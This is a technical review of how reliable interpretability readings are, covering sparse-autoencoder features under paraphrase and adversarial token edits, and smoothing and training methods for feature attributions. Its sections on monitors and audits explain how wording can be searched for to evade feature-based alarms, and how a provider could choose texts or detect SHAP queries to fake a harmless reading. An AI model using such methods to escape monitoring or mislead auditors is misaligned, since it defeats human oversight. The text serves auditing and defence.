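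Huang and colleagues measured how stable rare features are under paraphrasing. They trained TopK dictionaries on the eighth layer of GPT-2, had another language model paraphrase short web texts, and checked by hand that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. They called a feature rare if it was active on 0.5 to 5 percent of activations, and common if it was active on at least half.

Developers tend to increase the size of a dictionary and the number of active features, k, together. When Huang and colleagues went from 3,072 features with k = 32 to 12,288 features with k = 128, sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare features, from 0.683 to 0.617 for features of medium frequency, and from 0.998 to 0.956 for common features. Medium-frequency features lost just as much sensitivity as rare ones, although Huang and colleagues describe the loss as selective. Sensitivity was also lower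 after longer training. Rare features in the larger dictionary had a sensitivity of 0.793 after 200,000 training tokens and 0.585 after 10 million.

The experiment used dictionaries trained with every combination of three sizes and three values of k, to separate the effects of size and k. The table gives averages over the three sizes. A text counts as near the cutoff if its kth-highest and next-highest scores differ by less than 0.01.

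| k | Rare-feature sensitivity | Texts near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Dictionary size made little difference, with averages of 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 from the smallest dictionary to the largest. Raising k also reduced the reconstruction error, from 1.35 to 0.89 in the largest dictionary. A developer who chooses k only to minimize this error will therefore tend to choose a dictionary whose rare features are less reliable.

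If the scores stayed the same, raising k would lower the cutoff and give every feature already selected a wider margin, so a larger k need not make any particular feature less stable. Average stability could still fall, because the larger k also includes weak features that a smaller k would have left out. This suggests that an auditor can trust the highest-scoring features more than the rest of the list.

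The results by active margin, a feature's distance from the cutoff, support this. Huang and colleagues sorted the selected features into eight equal groups by margin. After paraphrasing, 94.1 percent of the features in the group nearest the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6 percent in the farthest group, whose features had an average rank of about 10 out of 128. In a sentence about the pop group BIGBANG, for example, the paraphrase replaced "transcends language" with "surpasses language barriers", and a feature that had held the last of the 128 places, with a margin of 0.022, fell to rank 155.

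The 94.1 percent figure probably overstates how often active features disappear. The eight groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of 295 text pairs, so they seem to include every selected feature, even those with negative scores that were never active. The BIGBANG feature may never have been active either, since Huang and colleagues warn that their examples show changes in selection, not confirmed losses of active features. Their test of a public JumpReLU dictionary for Gemma 2 9B avoids this problem because it counts only active features. In that test, 61.8 percent of features dropped out in the group nearest the threshold and 1.5 percent in the group farthest from it.

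An auditor should therefore record each feature's margin, meaning its distance from the cutoff, along with its value. A feature just below the cutoff is much weaker evidence that a concept is absent than a feature far below it. But no fixed limit for the margin would work for every model, because each dictionary has its own scale of scores, and a gap of 0.01 can be tiny in one and substantial in another. In the Qwen model that Huang and colleagues tested, 74 percent of texts were near the cutoff in the larger dictionary, yet rare features had a sensitivity of 0.929. In Gemma 2 9B, only 19 percent were near the cutoff, and sensitivity was 0.647.

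The effect of k may not be general either. Tian and colleagues found instead that sensitivity was higher in dictionaries with more active features, and that size also mattered. On Gemma 2 9B, Huang and colleagues also saw sensitivity fall slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647, as size alone increased. The two studies used different texts and filters, and mostly different selection rules, but neither explains the disagreement. An auditor would have to measure sensitivity for the dictionary under review instead of inferring it from k or size.

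For the GPT-2 results, Huang and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text before applying the dictionary, whereas an auditor would normally read features token by token. Their definition of rare also excludes features active on less than 0.5 percent of activations. In the largest dictionary, nearly three-quarters of the features that were ever active fall below that threshold. A feature for something that happens once in ten thousand tasks would probably be excluded.

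A feature can have low sensitivity and still work correctly. A rare feature may track a word or a grammatical form, in which case it should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word or form. If its label describes it as a concept, the error would be in the label. An auditor could test this by putting the original word into unrelated sentences and checking whether the feature activates.

### Training features to keep their place

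Huang and colleagues tried to make rare features more reliable with a change to training that they call pairwise rank stabilisation. The dictionary sees a text x and its paraphrase x′. For each feature i that is active on x, training adds the penalty

λ · max(0, γ − (aᵢ(x′) − B(x′)))

where aᵢ(x′) is the feature's score on the paraphrase and B(x′) is a smoothed average of the eight scores just below the cutoff. The penalty is zero if the feature's score exceeds that average by at least γ, which they set to 0.01. Otherwise training pushes the feature up relative to the competitors that might displace it. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

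The table compares this method with the alternatives on the largest GPT-2 dictionary. The last column gives the share of features that were ever active.

| Training | Rare-feature sensitivity | Reconstruction error | Features in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.585 | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Rank stabilisation | 0.707 | 0.888 | 96.7% |
| Reward the same active features on both texts | 0.655 | 0.886 | 96.6% |
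| Contrastive alignment of paired texts | 0.505 | 0.881 | 96.8% |
| Widen the gap at the cutoff for all texts | 0.428 | 3.584 | 73.2% |
| Widen the margins of rare features only | 0.562 | 0.819 | 97.3% |

Widening the gap for all texts halved the share of texts near the cutoff, as intended, but it also quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare features less reliable. Two other penalties on the gap had almost no effect. Rank stabilisation left as many texts near the cutoff as before and changed which features stayed above it.

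Huang and colleagues had used these texts to choose the settings, so they repeated the test on 1,712 new pairs. The method raised rare-feature sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555, which still leaves rare features unreliable. The standard dictionaries scored 12 points lower on the new texts than on the old ones. Sensitivity scores therefore depend heavily on the texts, and an auditor should choose texts that resemble the cases under review. On Qwen the method raised sensitivity only from 0.929 to 0.946, and on Gemma 2 9B it did not help (0.647 before, 0.639 after).

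A feature can also become more stable by being active more often, regardless of the text's meaning. In a further check on GPT-2, rank stabilisation raised the share of rare features that stayed active from 69.0 to 75.5 percent on the correct paraphrase and from 45.2 to 50.7 percent on paraphrases of unrelated texts. Most of the gain was thus matched by extra activity on texts with a different meaning, although Huang and colleagues report that few rare features became common. A provider who submits a high sensitivity score should have to report how often the same features are active on unrelated texts, since a feature that never switches off would score a perfect 1.

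## How far one changed word can move a dictionary reading

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measured how far a dictionary reading can change when someone searches for the most damaging edit to a single token. Paraphrase tests instead use rewordings that were not chosen to change the reading.

The tests used three language models: Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B with JumpReLU dictionaries, and Llama 3 8B with a TopK dictionary. Each of the four datasets paired two kinds of text: harmful instructions with harmless questions, business headlines with sports headlines, positive film comments with negative ones, and sentences about the arts with sentences about science. Each combination of model, dictionary and dataset had 200 pairs. Most texts were 5 to 30 tokens long.

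The researchers added "The previous sentence is about" after each text and read the dictionary at the last token, which was therefore always the same. For each position in the text, they used the model's gradients to search for the replacement token that would change the reading most. They also ran one search that added a token at the end. The published figures are averages over all these positions.

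The first outcome is the overlap between the strongest features before and after the change. They compared as many features as were active on the second text of the pair. The second outcome is whether the search could flip single features. They selected five such features for each text.

### What the search achieved

Changing one token typically left an overlap of only 20 to 30 percent with the original reading. In the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views", for example, replacing "Depot" with "UITableView", a term from iPhone programming, left an overlap of 24 percent. An earlier version of the paper, *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), reports that unrelated texts shared 31 to 33 percent on average before any change. The altered text's reading thus had no more in common with the original's than an unrelated text's would.

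The search could also move a reading towards that of a chosen text, nearly doubling the overlap between the two. One instruction asked for a tutorial on how to commit insider trading. Replacing "commit" with "Ethereum" raised the overlap between its reading and that of a question about analog watches from 29 to 58 percent.

The result for single features depended heavily on which features the researchers selected. The table combines the main results with the breakdown from the earlier version, which used ten features per text.

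| Outcome | Most damaging token | Synonym |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the original reading | 20–30% | 66–73% |
| Features active only on the original text, switched off | about 90% | – |
| Features active only on the second text, switched on | over 60% | – |
| Strongest features of the original text, switched off | 33–34% (earlier version) | 0% |
| Weakest features of the original text, switched on | 0% | 0% |

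People are most likely to quote the 90 percent figure, but it covers features chosen because the second text did not activate them. An auditor usually reads the strongest features first, and the search switched off only about a third of those. Li and colleagues suggest that some of the strongest features are active on almost any text, which would make them hard to switch off and uninformative. The weakest features may be impossible to activate, since many dictionaries contain entries that never become active.

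Informative features can also be vulnerable to a one-word change. The researchers took two clearly labeled features from Neuronpedia, a public directory of dictionary features, along with the texts that activated them most. One feature responds to words such as "hurled" and "fled". In its top text, a man named Washington "was stabbed several times" and then hurls a radio. Replacing "was" with "intelligence" switched the feature off at "radio". Labels are usually based on these top texts, so a feature can switch off even on a near-copy of the evidence for its own label. Two features are too few to show how often this happens.

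The figures are averages over positions, so an attacker who can pick the best position would do better. The researchers ran everything on a single graphics processor and expect longer searches to be more effective. But one token is a large part of a six-word headline, and the experiment does not show how much one token can change the reading of an audit transcript, which can run to thousands of tokens.

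### A harmless synonym

For comparison, Li and colleagues had another language model write 50 versions of each text, replacing one word with a synonym each time. The average overlap with the original reading was 73 percent for the smallest Gemma dictionary and 66 percent for Llama. None of the selected features flipped.

The zero offers limited reassurance because the features selected here were only the strongest and the weakest. The overlap was 66 percent, so about a third of the strongest features were no longer among the strongest. The Llama dictionary keeps a fixed number of features active, so most of those must have become inactive. A single synonym therefore does flip features, but they come from the middle and bottom of the list. This agrees with the evidence on selection cutoffs, where features far above the cutoff rarely dropped out.

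The two tests insert different kinds of words, and they also report different statistics. The search reports the worst replacement it found at each position, while the synonym test reports an average. An auditor would probably most like to know the worst result among natural synonyms, which neither test measures but which lies somewhere between their two results.

### Did the model change, or only the dictionary?

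A dictionary reading is a fixed function of the model's activation, so an unstable reading can come from the activation or from the dictionary. To find out which, Li and colleagues trained probes, simple linear classifiers that read one property per dataset directly from the activation: whether the text is harmful, about business, positive, or about the arts. Every probe was at least 90 percent accurate on the original texts. On 600 altered texts per probe, the share in which the probe missed the property rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the text changes left the model's internal representations largely intact and mostly affected the dictionary.

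That conclusion goes further than the probes allow. A linear probe computes a single number from the activation h,

p(h) = w · h + v

and reports the property if p is above zero. Any change in h at right angles to w leaves p exactly the same, however large the change is. In a model whose activation has thousands of dimensions, the probe is blind to all but one of them. Suppose a user asks for help with armed robbery instead of insider trading. Both requests are harmful, so a good probe gives the same answer, but a faithful reading should lose its features for finance and gain others. The probes show that the broad topic survived, and little about the rest of the activation.

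There is also evidence in the paper that the activation did move. One text asked for a bot that posts inflammatory comments. Replacing the word "a" with the Vietnamese "khó" sent one feature from rank 3 to rank 7,949. A near-tie at the cutoff can't explain a fall like that. Each feature's score is a linear function of h, so either this feature's score fell a long way or thousands of others rose past it, and both require a change in h. If the score fell by s, and wᵢ is the feature's row in the encoder matrix, then

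‖h − h′‖ ≥ s / ‖wᵢ‖

The dictionary may well have magnified the change, but it did not create it.

The earlier version used a different control, in which the model summarised each text before and after the change and a second model judged whether the summaries differed notably. It found no notable difference for 95 to 100 percent of one-token replacements. This is good evidence that the model still understood the text in much the same way, but weaker evidence that its computation stayed the same, since the computation can change without changing the output. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) found that rewrites that kept the meaning strongly shifted a model's internal geometry, sometimes more than edits that changed the meaning.

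Probes can also be unstable. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that ordinary typing errors made some probes miss malicious prompts whose intent the model still mostly recognised. Li and colleagues searched for changes that would disturb the dictionary, not the probes, but someone who knew that an auditor relied on a probe could search for changes that disturb it instead.

To tell whether a changed reading comes from the dictionary or the model, an auditor would measure how far the activation moved and compare that with the distance between activations for unrelated texts. If the activation moved only a little but the reading changed a lot, that suggests the dictionary is the cause. If the activation moved about as far as it would for an unrelated text, the new reading may be accurate.

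### Edit distance is a poor measure of meaning

The experiment treats a one-token change as a small change in meaning. Li and colleagues state this as an assumption. Let d be the edit distance between two texts, counted here in tokens, and let m be the distance between their meanings. They assume that meaning is bi-Lipschitz in edit distance, which is to say that there are fixed positive numbers L₁ and L₂ such that, for all pairs of texts,

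L₁ · d ≤ m ≤ L₂ · d

The right-hand side limits how much a few edits can change the meaning, and the left-hand side requires that many edits change it by at least a certain amount.

The left-hand inequality, L₁ · d ≤ m, fails for any exact paraphrase. If two texts differ by 20 edits and mean the same, the difference in meaning m is zero while L₁ · d is positive. Even if no paraphrase is exact, L₁ must be very small. If the 20 edits change the meaning by 0.01, on a scale where 1 is the distance between a sentence and its opposite, L₁ can be at most 0.01/20 = 0.0005.

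The right-hand side can still hold logically, but it is of little use in practice. "The agent may delete the logs" and "The agent may not delete the logs" are one edit apart, so L₂ must be at least 1. The two constants now differ by a factor of 2,000, and the edit distance hardly constrains the meaning.

Li and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that small edits usually change meaning only slightly. That is plausible for typical edits, but the search looks for exceptional ones. In one of their examples, the search replaced "sales" with "defenses" in the headline "Federated sales decline in August", and the overlap with a sports headline rose from 27 to 61 percent. The new headline does sound more like sport, so at least part of that change looks correct.

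*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests larger edits that preserve meaning. Karne had a language model paraphrase 300 English sentences, had native speakers check that the meaning was the same, and compared the features active at the last token in Gemma 3 27B. The two versions shared 63 percent of the features active in either. If both versions have equally many active features, this is about 77 percent on Li and colleagues' measure, slightly more than their models kept after a single synonym substitution. Karne also transliterated Serbian sentences from Cyrillic into Latin script, which changes practically every token but not the words themselves. The overlap was about 84 percent on the same measure. The models, dictionaries and reading positions differ between the two studies, so the exact gaps mean little. Still, changing many tokens clearly does not have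 to alter a reading more than changing one word does.

A better test would change something whose effect on the meaning is known. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) found that adding "loyal" to "There is a dog" activates more features associated with adjectives, as a faithful reading should show. For image models, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues altered chosen attributes to check whether features matched human-annotated concepts (*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, 2026). The match was sometimes worse in larger dictionaries.

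### Newer dictionaries and possible defences

No independent group appears to have repeated the worst-case search on these or newer dictionaries. The nearest test on newer dictionaries uses ordinary edits. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put up to five compatible adjectives in front of a noun and compared the features active at the noun. The adjectives left the noun's basic meaning intact (a yellow shovel is still a shovel), yet between 20 and 60 percent of its features typically switched off, and more did as adjectives were added.

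The results were broadly similar for Matryoshka dictionaries, whose nested training is meant to stop specific features from displacing general ones. In a TopK dictionary, some loss is unavoidable because each new feature replaces an old one. In a small Gemma 3 model, up to about 60 percent of the features lost in the middle layers had been active in earlier layers, so an auditor who reads several layers may recover some of the features missing from a single layer.

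Training has been of limited help so far. The rank stabilisation method of Huang and colleagues made rare features somewhat more reliable under paraphrasing in GPT-2 but not in Gemma 2 9B, and they did not test it against a deliberate search. Li and colleagues propose using such a search to find easily flipped features, so that analysts can set them aside. That seems sensible for a fixed set of texts, but a longer search may flip features that a shorter one did not.

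### Monitors and one-off audits

A monitor reads a model's features continuously and raises an alarm when a feature such as "security bypass" is active. Outsiders write much of the text it reads, and anyone trying to avoid the alarm needs only one wording that works. The worst-case figures are therefore the relevant ones, and they suggest that no alarm should depend on a single feature. Searching for such a wording requires access to a model and its dictionary, which public models provide. Keeping the weights secret helps, but changes found on one model also disturbed readings of others, though less. The replacement tokens in the published examples often look badly out of place, so a check for improbable words might catch many of them. An attacker could look for natural wording instead, and nobody has measured how much effort that would take.

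A monitor will miss some relevant messages even without an attacker. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described the sentence's content. These features still missed 7 to 15 percent of English paraphrases, depending on the layer. In the deepest layer he tested, they missed 26 percent of the same sentences in Serbian written in Latin script and 35 percent in Cyrillic.

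In a one-off audit, the reliability of a dictionary reading depends on who chooses the texts. If the auditor does, nobody has searched for a damaging token, and the synonym test is the better guide. The strongest features are then fairly safe to report, but about a third of the list may depend on the choice of a single word. The auditor can identify these by rereading the dictionary on a few dozen synonym versions of the texts and keeping only the features that stay active in nearly all of them. If the provider supplies the texts, it can use the weights and as much time as it likes to find wording that produces a harmless reading. The auditor should then reword the texts before reading any features, because rewording is likely to change a reading that depends on one carefully chosen token.

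## Ways to make explanations stable, and what they cost

Comparing explanations across several wordings of a text shows an auditor which parts to discard, but it doesn't make the explanation more stable. Researchers can make attributions more stable by averaging them over nearby inputs or by retraining the model so that its explanations change less. Averaging can make an attribution less faithful, and retraining changes the model and may lower its accuracy.

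### Rounding off the corners

The lender's rule, max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has an unstable gradient because the ReLU has a sharp corner where debt and late payments are equal. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with softplus when they compute the explanation:

softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^(βz)) / β

The smaller β is, the rounder the corner. The gradient of the lender's rule becomes

(s, 1 − s), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x₁ − x₂)))

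With β = 1, s is 0.5025 for the applicant with inputs (1.00, 0.99) and 0.4975 for the one with inputs (0.99, 1.00). Their maps now differ by about 0.007 and their inputs by 0.014, so the ratio falls from 100 to 0.5. The ratio never exceeds β/2 for this rule, so no other pair of applicants has a higher one.

The drawback is clear for an applicant with (1, 0), who has debt but no late payments. The model's gradient there is (1, 0), and late payments would have to rise to 1 before they affected the rating. The softplus map gives about (0.73, 0.27). An auditor would conclude from it that the rating is partly sensitive to late payments, which is false for this applicant.

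The other way to smooth the lender's gradient is SmoothGrad:

SmoothGrad(x) = average of ∇f(x + z), with z drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

For the lender's rule, the map's first number is the share of noisy copies in which debt exceeds late payments. The table compares the two methods at different strengths.

| Explanation | Largest ratio | Map at (1, 0) | Map at (1.00, 0.99) |
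|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | no limit | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 5 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.5 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 5.6 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.53, 0.47) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.56 | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.50, 0.50) |

With β = 10, the map at (1, 0) is almost exactly right again, and the explanation still has a finite Lipschitz constant. Each entry of the softplus map is within 0.01 of the true gradient whenever the applicant's two numbers differ by at least 4.6/β. Mild smoothing therefore makes the map less faithful only near the corner, but the affected region grows to include almost all inputs as the smoothing gets stronger.

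The smoothed map can be useful even near the corner. For the applicant with (1.00, 0.99), the gradient, (1, 0), is correct for tiny changes. But if debt falls by 0.5, the rating falls by only 0.01, because late payments are then the larger number. Someone who wants to know how to get a much better rating therefore learns more from the smoothed map, (0.52, 0.48), than from the gradient.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* that SmoothGrad is the ordinary gradient of a different model, the original blurred with the same noise. Likewise, the softplus map is the exact gradient of the softplus network, which with β = 1 rates the applicant with (1, 0) at 1.31 instead of 1. Each map is therefore faithful to a model that the lender does not use. A provider could make the softplus map faithful to the model in use by deploying the softplus network, but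 would then have to check the network's accuracy again.

### What the proofs guarantee

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that SmoothGrad is Lipschitz for any model whose gradient never exceeds some length G. Moving the input from x to x′ shifts the cloud of noisy copies without changing its shape. If the shift is small compared with σ, the two clouds mostly overlap, and a standard result (Pinsker's inequality) limits the total difference between them to ‖x − x′‖/σ. Since no gradient in either cloud is longer than G, the average gradient can change by at most

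(G/σ) · ‖x − x′‖

The published theorem gives the limit as G/(2σ), which is too small. For the lender's rule, G is 1 and the largest ratio is 0.56/σ, which is above the published limit of 0.5/σ. The proof omits a factor of 2 when it converts the difference between the clouds into a standard distance. An auditor who relies on the theorem should use G/σ.

The guarantee also covers a version of LIME. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues prove that if LIME draws its altered copies from the same normal distribution as SmoothGrad and fits an ordinary linear model to the outputs, its expected weights equal the SmoothGrad map. The proof does not apply to the default version of LIME, which first sorts each feature's values into bins. This may be why LIME does so badly in tests even though a version of it is provably stable.

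Both results hold only for an unlimited number of copies. If an auditor runs SmoothGrad on the lender's rule with 50 copies and the same noise each time, the map jumps by √2/50 ≈ 0.03 whenever one copy crosses the corner. These jumps are small, but they mean the explanation is still not Lipschitz. Halving the error takes four times as many copies. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues found that about 200 copies were enough for SmoothGrad on small networks trained on bankruptcy and online-shopping data, while their version of LIME needed more.

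G is hard to calculate for a large network, but Wang and colleagues give a limit that doesn't require it. If the model's output always lies between −F and F, the Lipschitz constant of SmoothGrad is at most 2F/σ². Any classifier that outputs probabilities satisfies this condition with F = 1, so an auditor could compute the limit without access to the model.

For photographs, however, the limit is too loose to rule anything out. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.15, a typical setting, the limit is about 89. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour photograph by one step out of 255 is a change of length 1.5, so the theorem allows the map to change by up to 135. But with this much noise the map can't be longer than about 5.3, so two maps can't differ by more than about 10.6.

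SmoothGrad helps in practice, though how much depends on the data. Wang and colleagues attacked the explanations of standard networks with changes of up to 2, 4, 8 and 16 per pixel value, and combined the results into one score for how far the map turned. On ImageNet, the score was 0.93 for the plain gradient and 0.49 for SmoothGrad. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, where they used half as much noise relative to the pixel range, the scores were 0.70 and 0.62. They multiplied both kinds of map by the input in these tests.

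### Attributions that remove features

SHAP, RISE and similar methods remove features from the input instead of using the gradient. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that these attributions are Lipschitz whenever the model is. If the model has a Lipschitz constant of L and the input has d features, then for SHAP

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖

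The factor for RISE is √d instead of 2√d. To be stable, a gradient explanation also needs a limit on how fast the gradient changes, which is why SHAP was stable for the lender's rule and the gradient explanation was not.

The lender's rule has L = 1 and d = 2, so the limit for SHAP is 2.83, but with (0, 0) as the reference, the largest ratio for applicants with non-negative numbers is about 1.14. For a loan model with ten features, the limit is 6.3 times L, which may still be useful. For a photograph with 150,528 values, it is 776 times L. Lin and colleagues call their limits conservative.

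The guarantee also depends on what replaces a removed feature. The limit above holds if the method fills in fixed reference values or values from randomly chosen people. Both can produce impossible applicants, which lets a provider detect SHAP's queries and answer them with a harmless model. A third option is to fill in only values that are plausible given the applicant's other features. Lin and colleagues prove that this protects against such tampering, because two models that agree on all realistic inputs then get the same attributions.

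The protection weakens the stability guarantee. In the formula, L becomes L + 2BM, where B is the largest output the model can produce and M measures how fast the plausible values change when the known features change. Suppose two features, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.99. M is then about 5, and if L and B are both 1, the guarantee is 11 times weaker. In Anders and colleagues' loan example, tax is a fixed share of income, so the correlation is 1, M is infinite, and the guarantee disappears. An auditor may therefore have to give up guaranteed stability in the case where protection against tampering matters most.

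### Training the model for stable explanations

If the stability of an explanation depends on the model, a provider can improve that stability during training. The simplest way is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, which tends to lower the model's Lipschitz constant. In experiments on wine quality and handwritten digit data, Lin and colleagues found that SHAP explanations became more stable as they increased weight decay.

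Gradient explanations call for a penalty on curvature. Wang and colleagues train the network to minimise

loss + λ · ξ

where ξ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss, the fastest rate at which the gradient can change in any direction. In a ReLU network, the second derivatives of the scores are zero everywhere except at the corners, where they do not exist. The researchers therefore calculate ξ from the curvature that arises when the network turns its scores into probabilities. The penalty does not measure the corners themselves, though it can make them less sharp by shrinking the gradients on either side.

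The table compares this penalty with two alternatives on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training trains the network to classify deliberately altered images correctly. IG-NORM searches during training for changes that disturb integrated gradients, and penalises the disturbance. The second column shows how far attacks turned the map, on the same scale as before, where standard training scored 0.70.

| Training | Turn of the map | Training accuracy | Minutes per pass through the data |
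|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature penalty | 0.45 | 81.2% | 11 |
| Adversarial training | 0.55 | 82.9% | 14 |
| IG-NORM | 0.12 | 49.5% | 26 |

IG-NORM produced by far the most stable maps, but its network misclassified about half of its training images. Some of those errors may be avoidable, since Wang and colleagues found that IG-NORM converged slowly and depended heavily on its starting weights. Their own penalty also reduced accuracy when λ was large. Raising λ from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered training accuracy from 81 to 62 percent and did not reliably make the explanations more stable.

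A stable map can still have an unstable ranking if many features are nearly tied. Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (2024), present a method called R2ET that also widens the gaps between features. It minimises

loss − λ₁ · Σ(Eᵢ − Eⱼ) + λ₂ · ‖H‖

where the sum runs over every pair of a feature i in the top k and a feature j outside it, and ‖H‖ is the size of the Hessian. The reasoning is similar to that behind the active margin of a dictionary feature. If the gap between two features is 0.1 and can close by at most 2 per unit of input change, no change smaller than 0.05 can swap them.

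Chen and colleagues attacked the explanations of models trained in several ways and recorded the percentage of top features that stayed among the top features. They counted the top eight for the first three datasets in the table, which use 16 to 28 features to describe people, and the top 50 for the others.

| Dataset | Standard | Softplus | Curvature penalty only | Gap reward only | R2ET (both) |
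|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers | 83.0 | 95.4 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 80.4 |
| Income (Adult) | 87.6 | 97.4 | 87.1 | 97.5 | 92.1 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 84.2 | 99.5 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 59.0 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 77.1 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| ADHD (graphs) | 45.5 | 42.5 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 71.6 |

No method was best in every case. For the models with few features, replacing ReLU with softplus worked better than R2ET. For images, softplus helped little, and most of the improvement came from penalising curvature. On the bank data, R2ET was slightly worse than standard training. The high percentages for the small datasets should be compared with chance, since two random lists of eight out of 16 features share half their entries on average.

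Measured stability depends as much on the attack used in the test as on how the model was trained. With standard training on COMPAS, 99.7 percent of the top features stayed among the top features after an attack that changed the scores as much as possible, but only 84.2 percent did after an attack that targeted the ranking. On the ADHD data, the figures were 81.1 and 45.5 percent. A provider that tests only with the first kind of attack will make its explanations look more stable than they are.

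The gain may also fail to carry over to another explanation method. Chen and colleagues trained R2ET on plain gradients and tested the models with integrated gradients. The share that survived rose from 82.8 to 90.4 percent on handwritten digits, but on the income data it fell from 71.8 percent with standard training to 54.0 percent with R2ET. An auditor should therefore repeat the stability test with the explanation method that the audit will use.

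The results support a weaker claim than the paper's title, which calls this stability free. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. They reported only models whose AUC was at most 0.02 below that of the standard model. The results therefore show that large gains in stability are possible within that limit, but not how much AUC a typical training run would lose.

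Unlike smoothing, training changes what the model computes, so the explanation can be stable and still faithful to the model in use. Chen and colleagues tested the explanations with three measures of faithfulness and describe them as faithful. An auditor should still repeat such tests, because Heo and colleagues also used a training term that rewards certain explanations, and they used it to falsify saliency maps.

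### Certificates for a different property

Some methods come with a certificate of stability, but an auditor should check what it certifies. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) treats an explanation as a list of selected features, such as the most important quarter of the patches in a photograph. The explanation counts as stable if the model, given only those patches, produces the same label as for the whole photograph, and keeps that label as more patches are added. The photograph itself stays the same, so the certificate does not limit how much the explanation can change when the photograph changes.

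If a photograph shows two dogs, the explanation of the original might select the patches with the left dog, while the explanation of a nearly identical copy selects those with the right dog. Adding patches to either selection leaves the label as "dog", so both explanations can receive a certificate even though they share no patches. The certificate is therefore closer to a strict sufficiency test for faithfulness than to a test of whether similar inputs get similar explanations. An explanation that selects every patch passes automatically.

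To get a guarantee, Xue and colleagues replace the classifier with an average of its answers on many copies of the input, each of which keeps every feature with probability λ. Adding one feature then changes a class probability by at most λ, because the classifier sees that feature in only a fraction λ of the copies. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities for the selected features, the label is safe as long as the number of added features is less than

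(p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

With λ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the bound comes to 1.4, so the certificate covers one added patch. Even a completely confident classifier can't get above 2 at this λ. A smaller λ extends the guarantee but hides more of each image, which lowers accuracy. The loss was especially large for ResNet-50 and smaller for a vision transformer and a language model. The certificate applies only to the averaged classifier, so it doesn't help an auditor unless the provider deploys that version.

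*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* avoids the replacement by having an auditor add random sets of up to r features and measure the share that leave the label unchanged. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 trials are enough to estimate this share to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, whatever the size of the model. If the label stays the same in all of 59 trials, the auditor can say with the same confidence that at most 5 percent of such additions would change it. The paper calls this result a certificate of hard stability, but a deliberate search could still find an addition that changes the label.

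In the same paper, mild averaging (λ of at least 0.5) often made the label more stable with little loss of accuracy. For images, LIME and SHAP selected features with more stable labels than gradient-based methods did. The methods showed no clear difference for text.

### When stability is free

Stronger smoothing makes a saliency map more stable but less faithful to the original map. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, prove limits on both effects and measure them in real networks. By stability they mean that the map stays similar when the network is retrained on different data, which they note does not imply stability against deliberate changes to the input. Their results on fidelity, or how close the smoothed map stays to the original, apply to SmoothGrad whatever its purpose.

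Their upper limit on the loss of fidelity is proportional to σ√m, where m is the number of input values. This limit can't hold for ReLU networks close to a corner. In the lender's rule, an applicant whose debt is barely larger than their late payments has a gradient of (1, 0). However small σ is, SmoothGrad gives about (0.5, 0.5) if the two numbers are close enough, a difference of about 0.71. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, however, the average loss of fidelity rose steadily with σ.

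SmoothGrad made the maps from different networks only somewhat more alike. Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate halves of a million ImageNet photographs and compared the 500 most important pixels in each network's map. The two lists shared roughly 57 pixels with plain gradients and about 109 with SmoothGrad at σ = 0.15 of the pixel range. An auditor who hopes to learn about the photographs, rather than about one training run, would still find that most of the list depends on the run.

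Under this definition of fidelity, every departure from the plain gradient counts as a loss, even near a corner, where the smoothed map may be more useful for the reader's question. Ye and Farnia conclude that the right amount of smoothing depends on the purpose. They recommend high fidelity for finding the cause of a wrong classification and high stability for discovering patterns in the data. Most audits resemble the first task, so an auditor should also ask for the unsmoothed map and the value of σ.

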